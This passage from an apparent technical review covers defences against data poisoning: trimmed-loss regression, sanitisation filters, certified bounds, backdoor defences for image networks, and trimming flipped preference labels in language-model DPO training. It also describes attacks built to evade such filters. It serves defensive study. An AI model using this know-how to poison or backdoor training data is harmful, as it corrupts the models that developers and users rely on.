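Changing these settings made the problem much harder. With 2,000 points and 20 features, every method slowed down when there were more than 15 outliers. The solver took about 10 seconds when the signal's variance was 50 times the noise's. When the ratio was 20, it solved only one dataset in ten within an hour, and when the ratio was 5, it solved none and left an average gap of 45%. Smaller outliers also left large gaps. So an attacker who keeps the poison close to the clean data makes the best subset harder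 to find as well as less useful.

A weak ridge penalty had a similar effect. At a tenth of the standard strength, the solver closed none of the ten problems.

Meng and colleagues also used 13 real datasets, setting the penalty so that the model discarded ten points from each. Their solver closed the gap on all seven smaller datasets in between 1 and 129 seconds. On the six larger ones, gaps of 5% to 17% remained after an hour. Gurobi with the new formulation solved the same seven and two of the larger ones, which took 16 and 33 minutes. Relative to the scale of the features, the ridge penalty in these tests was 20 times as strong as in the synthetic ones, so they were further from the difficult case of weak regularisation.

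Size is a poor guide to difficulty, so a defender can only find out how hard a dataset is by running the solver on it. One of the unsolved datasets has only 323 points, while one of the solved datasets has 1,573, and both have four features. Similarly, Gómez and Neto's method solved a problem with 500 points and 20 features in 10 seconds but failed to solve one with 50 points and four features within 10 minutes. They found synthetic data considerably easier than real data.

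Solving the problem exactly sometimes gives a better fit. On the 13 real datasets, with 5 to 20 points discarded, Meng and colleagues' solver found a lower objective than alternating minimisation, the usual heuristic, in more than half the cases. The heuristic's objective was more than 1% higher in over a tenth of them, and about 30% higher in the worst. These figures are for the training objective and do not measure how much better the models would predict clean data.

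### Hard cases and ordinary data

A proof of NP-hardness shows that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some datasets, but it doesn't show how common those datasets are. Mount and colleagues describe the datasets used for their own lower bounds as "rather pathological". The SVM proof uses points at exact positions along every axis, which no ordinary process would produce. If the clean points follow a clear pattern and the poison lies far from it, the best subset may be easy to find, as the synthetic experiments suggest.

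This is less reassuring in security than in ordinary statistics, because an attacker chooses part of the dataset. The attacker could look for positions that mislead a particular algorithm, as Bernholt did in building a dataset to defeat ltsReg. But the hardness proofs rely on choosing every point, whereas the attacker controls only p of them. A useful guarantee would therefore hold for any poison and make assumptions only about the clean data.

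Klivans, Kothari and Meka prove a guarantee of this kind for linear regression. Their error bound requires the clean features to be hypercontractive, and their algorithm also requires this property to have a short algebraic proof, as it does for normally distributed features. If an attacker replaces a small enough share of the points, changing both features and responses, and there is enough data, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and returns a model whose error on clean data is close to the best possible.

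This is consistent with the hardness results because the algorithm does not have to find the best subset and works only when the assumption holds. It replaces the search over subsets with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem. This program is far larger than the dataset, so the result is more important as theory than as a practical method.

### Optimisation error and the wrong objective

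A trimmed model can be wrong because the algorithm missed the best subset, or because the best subset contains poison. An exact solver prevents only the first error. For the seven numbers with poison at 9, it avoids the local minimum at 5.4 and finds the clean set. With poison at 5, it proves that the subset 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 has the lowest loss, but that subset's mean is still nearly twice the clean mean.

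An exact solver can still help a defender who is testing on data with known poison. If an approximate method gives a poor model and the exact optimum gives a good one, a better search is worth the computing time. If the exact optimum also gives a poor model, the defender needs a different z, a different loss or better information about where the data came from.

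## Solving it approximately by alternating between fitting and selecting

Fitting a model to a given kept set is easy, and so is choosing the best kept set for a given model. Alternating minimisation starts from a guess and repeats these two steps until the loss stops falling. It is fast but may stop at a subset far from the best one.

TRIM, the regression defence of Jagielski and colleagues, works in this way. In the notation used here, the algorithm is:

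```
TRIM(n training points, number of points to discard z)
  S = a random set of n − z points
  θ = the model fitted to S
  R = the loss of θ on S
  repeat
    S = the n − z points with the smallest squared residuals under θ
    θ = the model fitted to S
    R_old = R
    R = the loss of θ on S
  until R = R_old
  return θ
```

The loss is the mean squared residual on the kept set plus any penalty on large weights.

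### Why the loss never rises

Let S and θ be the kept set and model before a pass through the loop, and S′ and θ′ the ones after it. Write L(S, θ) for the loss of θ on S. Then:

L(S′, θ) ≤ L(S, θ), because S′ holds the n − z smallest squared residuals under θ

L(S′, θ′) ≤ L(S′, θ), because θ′ is the best model for S′

Together these inequalities give L(S′, θ′) ≤ L(S, θ), so no pass can raise the loss. The result also holds with a penalty on the weights, since the penalty has the same value on both sides of the first inequality.

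The loop must also end, because there are only C(n, z) possible kept sets and the algorithm can't return to one it has left. Every pass except the last lowers the loss, and each kept set has only one lowest loss, so returning to a set would require the loss to rise. Jagielski and colleagues give no better limit on the number of passes, but in their experiments TRIM needed a few dozen at most. In their proof, they measure the loss just before refitting, half a pass earlier than in their algorithm. This doesn't affect the argument. In software, rounding can make two equal losses look different, so it is safer to stop when the kept set no longer changes.

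In the running example, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 9 with z = 2, suppose the random start is 1, 2, 3, 9, 9. Its mean is 4.8 and its sum of squared residuals is 60.8. Selecting the five points nearest to 4.8, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and one of the 9s, lowers the sum to 43.8. Refitting to their mean of 3.8 lowers it to 38.8. The next selection replaces the 9 with 0 and lowers the sum to 26.2, and refitting gives the clean mean of 2 and a sum of 10. Another pass keeps the same five points, so the algorithm stops.

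### The same step in FAST-LTS

Statisticians used this step for years before TRIM. Peter Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen called it the C-step, for "concentration", and built two algorithms on it: FAST-MCD, which looks for the most compact subset of a cloud of points, and FAST-LTS, which computes least trimmed squares. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes both and notes that the selection doesn't require a full sort, so for a fixed number of features a C-step in FAST-MCD takes time proportional to n. Zuo traces approximate algorithms for least trimmed squares back further, to one Hawkins published in 1994.

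Jagielski and colleagues say that robust statistics inspired their method, and describe their contribution as applying trimmed optimisation to regularised regression under attack. The regularised version wasn't new either, since *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* had combined C-steps with a LASSO penalty in 2013. The new part of TRIM was the test against an adversary.

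FAST-LTS is the more careful algorithm of the two, because it doesn't rely on a single start. For a model with d coefficients, it works as follows:

1. Draw d points at random and fit the model that passes exactly through them. If they do not determine a unique model, add more points until they do.
2. Keep the n − z points closest to that model.
3. Apply two C-steps.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for many random draws, and select the ten results with the lowest loss.
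5. Apply C-steps to those ten until they converge, and return the best.

Stopping after two C-steps saves time, because most of the runs that will reach the best solution already have a clearly lower loss by then. With a LASSO penalty, each refit is an iterative optimisation, and *Fast algorithm for sparse least trimmed squares via trimmed-regularized reformulation* (2024) describes FAST-LTS as particularly slow in that case.

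The method is still in use. *A Repeated Measurements Approach to SoH Battery Modelling of Cyclic Aged Data* (2026) applies a nonlinear version, credited to Hawkins and Khan, to remove outliers from measurements of ageing batteries. That version refines only the best of its random starts and, according to the study, may converge to a local minimum.

### Bad starting points

If TRIM starts from 2, 3, 4, 9, 9 in the running example, the mean is 5.4. The clean points in this set are 3.4, 2.4 and 1.4 from the mean, and each 9 is 3.6 away. The excluded points, 1 and 0, are further away, at 4.4 and 5.4, so TRIM keeps the same five points at every step and the error stays at 45.2. If TRIM starts from the mean of all seven points, which is 4, the 9s are the furthest away. It removes both in one step and reaches the optimum, with an error of 10.

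Of the 21 possible random starts, 17 lead to the optimum and two never do. The other two have a mean of exactly 5, which leaves three points tied for the last two places, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks the tie.

A fit to all the data is a poor starting point when the attacker can choose the features. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = wx, the clean points are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the attacker adds (20, 0). The correct slope is 1, but least squares on all five points gives 0.07. The poisoned point has a residual of only 1.4, while the clean point (4, 4) has the largest, at 3.7. With z = 1, the algorithm discards (4, 4) and the slope falls to 0.03. The point (4, 4) still has the largest residual, so the algorithm discards it again and makes no further progress. The sum of squared residuals on the points it keeps is 13.5, whereas keeping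 the four clean points would give zero.

Starting from a random kept set does no better here. Four of the five possible sets contain the poisoned point, and all four lead to the same wrong answer. But if the algorithm draws one point and fits the line through it, as FAST-LTS does, four of the five draws give a slope of 1 and lead to the optimum. The advantage of small draws grows with the dataset. With 20 poisoned points among 100 and z = 20, only about one in 5 × 10²⁰ random kept sets is clean, while three random points are all clean about half the time.

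This advantage disappears as the number of coefficients rises. With 20% poison, a draw of ten points is entirely clean 11% of the time, so 500 draws are almost certain to include a clean one. A draw of 30 points is clean only 0.12% of the time, so more than half the time none of 500 draws would be clean. Sparse least trimmed squares avoids this problem by drawing only three points, regardless of the number of features, since LASSO can fit a model to fewer points than coefficients. A model fitted to three points may be crude, but it only has to rank the data well enough for the first C-step.

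### Restarts and how to compare them

TRIM as published uses one random start. A defender can easily run it several hundred times and keep the model with the lowest loss, provided all the runs use the same z. If the runs end at very different losses, the problem has several local minima. Even if they all reach the same loss, they may have missed the best subset. Bernholt's dataset, built to defeat R's routine, shows that restarts can fail almost every time.

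The defender can also start from a robust fit. In the running example, the median of all seven points is 3, and one step from there removes both 9s. For the line through the origin, the median of the five ratios y/x is 1, the correct slope. The alternating steps never raise the trimmed loss, whatever the starting fit. A least-absolute-deviations fit is a risky start, however, because leverage points can control it.

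The model with the lowest loss isn't always the best one. If the poisoned points are two 5s instead of the 9s, a run that starts at the clean mean of 2 stays there and removes all the poison. But a defender who compares final losses will prefer any run that ends up keeping 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, because its loss is lower. More restarts make it more likely that some run will end there.

A seven-point example in Zuo's article shows how easy it is to confuse a failed search with an unsuitable objective. Five points rise from left to right, and two, which Zuo regards as outliers, lie at the lower right. R's routine ltsReg returned the ordinary least-squares line fitted to all seven, and Zuo blames the algorithm. But the five points Zuo regards as good have a sum of squared residuals of 6.04, and another five, including both supposed outliers, have a smaller sum of 5.97, so an exact solver would not have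 returned Zuo's preferred line either.

The least-squares line probably comes from a reweighting step that usually follows the trimmed fit. This step estimates the typical size of a residual, then refits the model with less weight on points that look like outliers. If no points look like outliers, the refit is ordinary least squares. *RobPy* (2024), which presents a Python package of the same name, explains that reweighting makes the estimate more efficient. Reweighting has a drawback for a defence, because the final fit may bring back discarded points and no longer uses exactly n − z points.

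By default, RobPy draws 500 starts, applies two C-steps to each and continues with the best ten, but it keeps only half of the data. A defender who wants to discard 10% has to set the kept share to 0.9 and turn reweighting off. The default random seed is fixed at 42, so an attacker who knew the size and order of the training set could work out which starts the software would try. An unpredictable seed prevents this without adding computation.

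### The original tests of TRIM

The 2018 experiments used datasets of warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices. Jagielski and colleagues took 1,400 records from each and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. They poisoned ridge and LASSO models at rates from 4% to 20%, using the most damaging attack they had found for each dataset and model, and averaged the results over five runs.

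TRIM's test error was at most 1% higher than that of a model trained on unpoisoned data. With LASSO on the house price data, it was 6.42% lower, which can happen if trimming also removes unhelpful clean points. Without a defense, the strongest attack on ridge regression raised the error on the house price data to about 60 times that of the unpoisoned model.

The experiments compared TRIM with Huber regression and two methods that reject points. RANSAC fits models to random samples until it finds one with few enough outliers, and RONI rejects training points that worsen a model's predictions. In the comparisons most favourable to TRIM, its error was lower than Huber's by a factor of 1,295, RANSAC's by 75 and RONI's by 71, but these ratios aren't typical. On the house prices with ridge regression, for example, RANSAC reduced the error to 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model, while RONI left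 it 18% higher than with no defence.

TRIM was also the fastest. It took about 0.02 seconds on the house price dataset, compared with 0.33 for RANSAC, 7.86 for Huber and 15.69 for RONI. At that speed, 500 restarts of TRIM would take about ten seconds.

Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the true value of p. RANSAC also got some of this information, because it accepted a model only if it found fewer outliers than there were poisoned points. They also chose RANSAC's sample size from five candidates by comparing errors. So TRIM's advantage over RANSAC doesn't come from knowing p alone. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were designed to damage an undefended model. An attacker who expects trimming would place the points differently, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later did this successfully.

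The results do show that these attacks failed to trap the algorithm. The house-price model had 275 features, so a small random draw would almost never have been clean, and TRIM's one random starting set must have contained poison in nearly every run. TRIM still found a good model, which means the poisoned points had large residuals even under a poisoned fit. The attack point at (20, 0) doesn't have a large residual under the fit it produces.

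### Proda: enough small groups that one is clean

*With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes Proda, a defence that fits a model to each of many small random groups of points. Each group serves as a random start, and a defender can work out how many are needed. For each model, Proda keeps the n − z points closest to it, refits once, and records the mean squared residual. It then returns the kept set with the lowest mean squared residual.

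Let q be the poisoned share of the data and m the number of points in a group. The chance that a group is entirely clean is about (1 − q)ᵐ. With g groups, the chance that none of them is clean is:

(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)ᵍ

To hold this below a small number ε, the defender needs at least

g = ln ε / ln(1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)

groups. Wen and colleagues set ε to 0.00001. In the running example q is 2/7 and a single point is enough to fit a mean, so ten groups suffice. Any group that consists of a clean number leads straight to the clean set.

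For a linear model, a group must have at least one more point than there are features. At a poisoned share of 20%, the number of groups grows quickly:

| Points in a group | Chance that a group is clean | Groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26% | 38 |
| 28 | 0.19% | about 5,900 |
| 50 | 0.0014% | about 807,000 |
| 276 | about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 6 × 10²⁷ |

The last row is the minimum for the full 275-feature house-price dataset. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the defence on only the first three to eight features of each dataset, citing computational limits. They describe Proda's running time as logarithmic and TRIM's as exponential in the worst case. But the number of groups grows exponentially with group size, and so with the number of features. TRIM's worst case assumes that it visits every possible subset, which nobody has observed in practice. A defender can also stop TRIM after any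 pass and have a model whose loss, as TRIM measures it, is no higher than the previous one's.

The published running times equal the number of groups divided by 1,000, so they are calculated rather than measured. On that basis, TRIM averaged 0.021 seconds, while Proda with groups of 50 took about 807 seconds.

On three of the four datasets, Proda with small groups removed less of the damage than TRIM, and on the fourth, a dataset of bicycle rentals, the two were equal. As the groups grew, Proda caught up. A clean group does not guarantee a good model, because a line fitted to a few noisy points can rank the rest of the data badly. Larger groups reduce this problem but are less likely to be clean.

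Setting the budget too low did the most harm. When Wen and colleagues assumed 10% poison and the true rate was 20%, the error on house prices was 0.075, compared with 0.03 for clean training. With the correct 20%, it was 0.005. An error so far below the clean one suggests they measured it on the kept points, where discarding the worst-fitting points lowers the error. For the bicycle rentals, the error was about 10⁻¹⁹, a nearly perfect fit. These figures measure how well each method minimised the trimmed loss, but are weak evidence of how well it predicts new data.

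Proda is close to FAST-LTS with a single C-step per start. Its final models have not converged, so a defender could apply further C-steps to the best few. This would take little extra time and could only lower their loss.

### Trimming while a neural network trains

With a neural network, neither the fit nor the stopping rule is as clean. Training by gradient descent doesn't find the best parameters for a kept set, so the proof that the loss never rises no longer applies. Shen and Sanghavi run a fixed number of rounds instead, in a procedure they call iterative trimmed loss minimisation:

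1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Keep the n − z training examples with the smallest losses.
3. Train on those examples, and return to step 2 until the chosen number of rounds is over.

In their image experiments, Shen and Sanghavi restart the network from random parameters in each round so that the procedure is less likely to settle in a bad local minimum. They also stop training early in the first few rounds, because a large network can eventually memorise even wrong labels, after which the bad examples have losses as low as the rest. They found that early in training the network was more accurate on the clean examples than on the bad ones in all four settings they examined.

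For linear models they prove that the procedure converges. After each round, the distance between the fitted and the true coefficients is at most half the previous distance, plus a term that depends on the noise in the clean responses. Without noise, ten rounds would reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. The theorem doesn't require a good starting point, but it does assume that:

- the bad points have wrong responses but unaltered features
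- every large subset of the data determines all the coefficients well
- the clean share of the data is above a certain threshold, whose value the theorem does not state
- the defender discards more points than are bad, so z is greater than p
- n is large enough, roughly in proportion to d log d

The first condition excludes leverage attacks such as the point at (20, 0). The noise term doesn't shrink to zero as the dataset grows. Their simulations with 100 coefficients confirmed this, because more data did not reduce the error when the noise was large.

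Shen and Sanghavi also consider data that follow several linear models, as would happen if the attacker's points all lay on a second line. In that case, their result requires the algorithm to start closer to the right model than to any other.

The procedure worked well on image labels. A network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after some of the labels were changed. The errors were either random, where an image could get any wrong label, or systematic, where all the mislabelled images of one class got the same wrong label. The trimming procedure discarded a share of the data five percentage points larger than the true share of bad labels.

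| Clean share | Type of error | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, trimmed | Accuracy, clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 80% | systematic | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 50% | random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70% | random | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| 90% | random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Trimming recovered most of the lost accuracy in every row. But as with TRIM, Shen and Sanghavi set z from the true number of bad examples, and the wrong labels were not chosen to defeat the defence.

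Repeated rounds matter more when the first model is poor. In another experiment, the training data for an image generator was 70% handwritten digits and 30% pictures of clothing. Digits made up 78% of the images the method selected after one round, 86% after three and 97% after five.

### Low loss and backdoors

Shen and Sanghavi's most surprising result is that trimming can work against backdoors, which it ought to handle badly. They put a small mark on 250 CIFAR-10 images and labelled them as a target class. After ordinary training, the network assigned 96% to 98% of marked test images to that class. They then ran four rounds with early stopping and one full round, keeping 98% of the data. This reduced the rate to between 0.1% and 1.3% and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images. They report that the defence performed poorly without early stopping.

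Later work has mostly found the opposite. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the training loss under nine backdoor attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. The stronger the attack, the faster the loss on the poisoned images fell. Trimming after early stopping would then keep poisoned images and discard clean ones.

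Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, observed the same pattern with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. After training, most of the images with the lowest losses carried the trigger. When they retrained on the half of the data with the lowest losses, the poisoned images became even more concentrated among the lowest losses. A defender who discarded the 10% of images with the highest losses could keep every poisoned image, which would raise their share from 10% to 11.1%.

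Their own defence, HARVEY, reverses the usual rule. It trains a network on the low-loss images until the network specialises in the backdoor, then discards most of the images the network fits well. The network also fits clean images from the target class well, so a further step recovers those. The final model trains on the remaining and recovered images. In their tests, this reduced the success rate of every attack to below 2%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy.

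The conflict with Shen and Sanghavi's result probably arises because the attacks differed in strength. Their 250 marked images were 0.5% of the training set, compared with 10% in Zhao and Wressnegger's main tests. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a comparison of many attacks and defences, found that networks learn poisoned images faster when there are more of them and when the trigger is stronger. But it also found that under BadNets, an attack that stamps a small pattern on images much as Shen and Sanghavi did, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. The network still eventually learned the backdoor well.

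Poisoned images in a backdoor attack also reinforce one another more than random label errors do. *BackdoorBench* suggests that they push the network in a consistent direction because they share one target class. Randomly mislabelled images have no common rule, so the network has to memorise them one by one, which takes longer. Low loss is therefore a reasonable sign of a clean example when the errors are random, but against a backdoor it may mark either the clean images or the poisoned ones, depending on the attacker's choices. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still lists Shen and Sanghavi's method among the defences that work during training, but a defender should not rely on it against backdoors without knowing how fast the network learns the trigger.

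### Trimming by possible harm in language-model training

Developers often train a language model on pairs of responses, each labelled with the response people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model directly from these pairs. An attacker who flips some of the labels can steer the model towards behaviour they choose. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) trim such data without using the loss.

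Their analysis covers models whose preference between two responses depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a pair's label changes the pair's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. The size of that change depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, so it is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped. The defender can therefore calculate each pair's possible impact before training and discard the z pairs with the largest. Because the kept set never changes, the defender doesn't have to repeat the selection or worry about a bad starting point.

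This limits what an attacker could do without trying to identify what the attacker did. Let A be the sum of the z impacts removed and δ the largest impact that remains. With at most z flipped labels among n pairs, Yang and colleagues prove that the gradient differs from that of ordinary training on the clean data by at most:

(zδ + A)/n + zδ/(n − z)

The first term accounts for the effect of discarding pairs that may be clean, and the last for the effect of flipped pairs that remain. Without any defence, the same number of flips could change the gradient by at most A/n. The formula is never smaller than that, so it alone does not show that trimming helps. Yang and colleagues give a tighter version that uses the actual gradient of the discarded pairs, since their individual gradients may partly cancel out. They state that their guarantee does not show that one defence is better than another.

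In experiments on three preference datasets, trimming helped most when the flipped labels were concentrated on high-impact pairs. If all pairs have similar impacts, discarding the z pairs with the highest impact removes good data and leaves the attacker with almost as much influence as before. The experiments also tested a gentler version that reduces the weight of high-impact pairs instead of removing them, which keeps more of the clean information. The theory does not extend to full neural networks, for which the paper reports only preliminary experiments on small models.

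## How this differs from cleaning the data before training

Data sanitisation avoids trimming's search over subsets. The defender scores every point using a rule separate from training, discards the points with the worst scores, and trains as usual on the rest. Most rules take little compute, and the defender can train any kind of model on the remaining points.

### Six sanitisation rules

Most research on sanitisation concerns classification with two classes. The common rules work as follows:

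- The L2 filter computes the centre of each class, which is the mean of its feature vectors, and discards the points furthest from their own centre.
- The slab filter measures the same distance only along the line that joins the two class centres. It ignores how far a point lies to the side of that line.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour and discards the most isolated points.
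- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, discards the points with the largest losses, and trains again on the rest.
- RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", trains trial models with and without a point. It rejects the point if including it lowers the accuracy on validation data by more than a threshold.
- DBSCAN, a clustering method, takes a radius r and a count MinPts. A core point has more than MinPts points within r of it, itself included. A border point lies within r of a core point, and every other point is an outlier. Core and border points within r of each other form clusters, and the defender keeps the largest cluster in each class.

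In the running example, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 9, the mean is 4, so the L2 filter with z = 2 discards both 9s, which are farthest from it. The loss filter does the same, because each point's loss is its squared distance from the mean. DBSCAN with r = 1 and MinPts = 1 finds two clusters, 0 to 4 and the pair of 9s, and keeps the larger. The nearest-neighbour filter's result depends on k. With k = 1, each 9 is at distance 0 from the other, while every clean number is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the filter discards two clean numbers. With k = 2, each 9 is 5 away from its second-nearest neighbour, so the filter discards both 9s.

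RONI is usually the slowest of the six. Paudice and colleagues object that it has to retrain and re-evaluate the model for every point, and that it can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features. RONI can use small subsets to save time, but *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticises it for needing many samples and for not specifying how to draw the subsets, a choice that can affect how much poison it finds.

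RONI's threshold is also hard to set, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). RONI worked best when the threshold started high and was lowered in stages, since the remaining poison does less measurable harm as the training set gets cleaner. Even so, it missed most of the attack points that did little harm individually. A variant that measured the harm to the attacker's intended target found more of them but still missed most.

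### What the separate rule cannot see

Sanitisation has no access to the final model, so it can miss poison that trimming would find easily. For example, an attacker might add (4, 1) to the clean points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4) when the model is a line through the origin, y = wx. Both coordinates of the added point are ordinary values, but their combination is wrong. The centre of the five points in the (x, y) plane is (2.8, 2.2). The poisoned point is 1.7 away from it, while (1, 1) and (4, 4) are each 2.2 away, so with z = 1 the L2 filter discards one of these two clean points. If it discards (4, 4), the slope falls to 0.6, which is worse than the 0.74 that least squares gives with no defence. Trimming discards (4, 1), because a slope of 1 fits the other four points perfectly.

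The opposite can happen when an attacker uses leverage. A poisoned point at (20, 0) is 14.1 away from the centre of the data and no clean point is more than 5.1 away, so the L2 filter removes the poisoned point. But alternating minimisation keeps it when started from a fit to all five points.

The methods also differ in where the budget enters and in what they guarantee.

| Method | What it minimises or ranks by | Role of the final model | Where the budget enters | Guarantee |
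|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming, solved exactly | loss, over the model and kept set together | chosen jointly with the kept set | size of the kept set | bounded error on at least n − z − p clean points, if z is at least p |
| L2 and slab | distance from the class centre | none | number discarded, or a fixed radius | bound for a given dataset, if the centres are known |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the k-th neighbour | none | number discarded | none in general |
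| Loss filter | loss under a first model | none, but the first model is of the same kind | number discarded | none in general |
| RONI | change in validation accuracy | none, but trial models stand in for it | no count, only a threshold on harm | none in general |
| DBSCAN | local density | none | radius, adjusted to keep n − z points | exact separation of dense clean data from distant poison |

To be safe, a defender who filters each class separately has to allow for the whole budget in each class, which could double the number of discards. Suppose there are 500 clean points in each of two classes, and the attacker adds 30 points, all with the same label. These are 2.9% of the whole dataset but 5.7% of their class. A filter that discards 5% of each class removes at most 27 of the 530 points in that class, so at least three poisoned points remain even if the filter ranks every point correctly.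 The trimmed support vector machine needs only one budget, because the optimisation divides the discards between the classes.

### Where the two approaches overlap

The loss filter is one round of alternating minimisation. It fits all the data, selects the points to keep, refits to those and stops. A second round can matter when one extreme point hides another by pulling the first fit towards it. If the two 9s are changed to 7 and 30, the mean of all seven numbers is 6.7. The 7 is now the closest point to the mean, and the filter discards 30 and 0. The remaining points have a mean of 3.4, which is further from 7 than from 0, so a second round discards the 7 instead of the 0 and recovers the clean mean of 2.

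More rounds do not always help. If the poisoned points are two 6s, the mean of all seven points is 3.1, and the two points furthest from it are 0 and one of the 6s. Refitting without them gives a mean of 3.2. The second round discards the same two points, so the process stops, with a sum of squared residuals of 14.8. The loss filter and the alternating algorithm therefore both discard the clean 0 and keep a poisoned 6. An exact solver would find the clean set, because its sum of squared residuals is 10.

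SEVER, a defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues include in their review, also falls between the two approaches. It trains a model and computes each point's gradient, the direction in which that point would move the parameters. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the gradients vary most, discards points with extreme values in that direction, and trains again. As in trimming, the model influences which points are removed, but SEVER scores points by their gradients rather than their loss.

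Even DBSCAN uses the budget z. In theory, the user sets its radius r from the geometry of the clean data, but a defender does not know that geometry. In *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang instead fix MinPts at a small number and adjust r until the largest cluster has n − z points. A defender who cannot justify a value of z for trimming therefore has the same problem with this version of DBSCAN.

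For backdoors, theory connects the two tasks more closely. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that filtering out enough of the backdoored examples is statistically necessary and sufficient for learning a classifier that resists the trigger. The result assumes that the learner then minimises a robust loss, which scores each input by the worst prediction under permitted changes to it. It establishes how much information a successful defence needs, but not which filter to use.

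### Certified bounds for filtered data

A certified defence has a proven limit on the damage that any attack within the budget can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such limits for a defender who filters the data and then trains by minimising the loss. In their simplest case, the defender knows the true class centres, so the attacker's points cannot change the filter.

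Let F be the region in which the filter accepts points, with α again the ratio of poisoned to clean points. Suppose also that the filter keeps all the clean data. If θ̂ is the model trained on everything that passes, then for any other model θ,

clean loss of θ̂ ≤ clean loss of θ + α × (the largest loss of θ anywhere in F)

The clean loss here is an average over the clean points. Because losses are never negative, the clean loss of θ̂ is at most its combined loss on clean and poisoned points. Training minimises the combined loss, so no θ has a lower combined loss than θ̂. Every surviving poisoned point lies in F, so the poison adds at most α times θ's largest loss on F. The inequality holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the one that gives the tightest bound.

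Suppose a filter for the running example accepts numbers within 4 of the true mean of 2, so F runs from −2 to 6. With two poisoned points and five clean ones, α is 0.4. The model θ = 2 has a clean loss of 2 and a worst loss in F of 16, so the certificate limits the clean loss to 2 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.4. The most damaging attack inserts two 6s, which moves the estimate to 3.1 and raises the clean loss to 3.3. The certificate is correct but loose because it also includes the loss on the poisoned points.

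A filter computed from the received data gives much weaker protection than a fixed one. Suppose the attacker can add four points. If the filter is fixed around 2, the worst choice is four 6s, which raise the clean error to 5.2. But if the filter is centred on the mean of all the received data, the attacker can add four points at 9.2. These move the centre to 5.2, so they are 4 away and still within the limit. The filter keeps all four but discards the clean points 0 and 1, which are now too far from the centre. The estimate becomes 6.5 and the clean error rises to 22.6.

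Steinhardt and colleagues analysed both kinds of filter. Their bound is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for training and test error to agree, and that discarding clean outliers has little effect on the model. They also constructed attacks that often came close to the bound, so the method can show that a dataset is vulnerable as well as that it is safe. Datasets of handwritten 1s and 7s and of dog and fish photographs resisted attack even with a simple defence. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, 3% poison could raise the test error from 12% to 23%. The same rule can evidently be adequate for one dataset and nearly useless for another. Ding and colleagues, summarising this work, observe that an attack is easier to hide in a high-dimensional dataset.

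Later certificates cover the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that a given training algorithm could reach under any permitted change to the data. The defender chooses the model and algorithm beforehand, so this method could be used to assess many proposed defences. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) provides the first general certificates for ordinary training that are both sound and complete, meaning that the method certifies a model if and only if no attack within the budget could break it. Like exact trimming, solving mixed-integer programs can take exponential time.

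Another family of certified defences divides the training set into parts, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among the models. An inserted point enters only one part, so p points can change at most p votes. If the winning class leads the runner-up by more than 2p votes, those points cannot change the prediction. These defences neither trim nor sanitise the data. Each model learns from only a small part of it, which can lower accuracy when there is no attack.

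### Attacks that pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested attackers who take the filter into account. The filters included L2, slab, nearest neighbours, the loss filter and one that discards points far from the flat subspace that best fits the data. The attacker added 3% poison, and the defender discarded 5% of each class. Test error still rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam detection dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against them.

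The successful attacks placed poisoned points close to one another, so that they did not look isolated, and maximised the damage while keeping each point's score within the normal range. The defender ranked the points wrongly. Discarding too few points does not explain the failure by itself, because the defender could discard more points overall than the attacker could add. Exact trimming has a similar weakness, as the two 5s showed, so these results are not evidence that it would have stopped the same attacks.

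Paudice and colleagues built an outlier filter for linear classifiers that does not require knowing what share of the data is poisoned. It removed most of the effect of attacks designed to maximise damage without avoiding detection. Label flips, which leave the features of real points unchanged, were much harder to detect. Label flipping does less harm than the other attacks to a classifier with no filter, but it did more harm once the filter was in place. A defender who tests a filter only against the attack that does the most harm to an unfiltered model can therefore overestimate how well the filter works.

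Attackers can also put poison in the middle of a class. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) examines an attack whose points lie near a class mean and close to one another. These are the last points the L2 filter would remove. Filters that detect unusually tight clusters can find them, but would miss poison that is more spread out.

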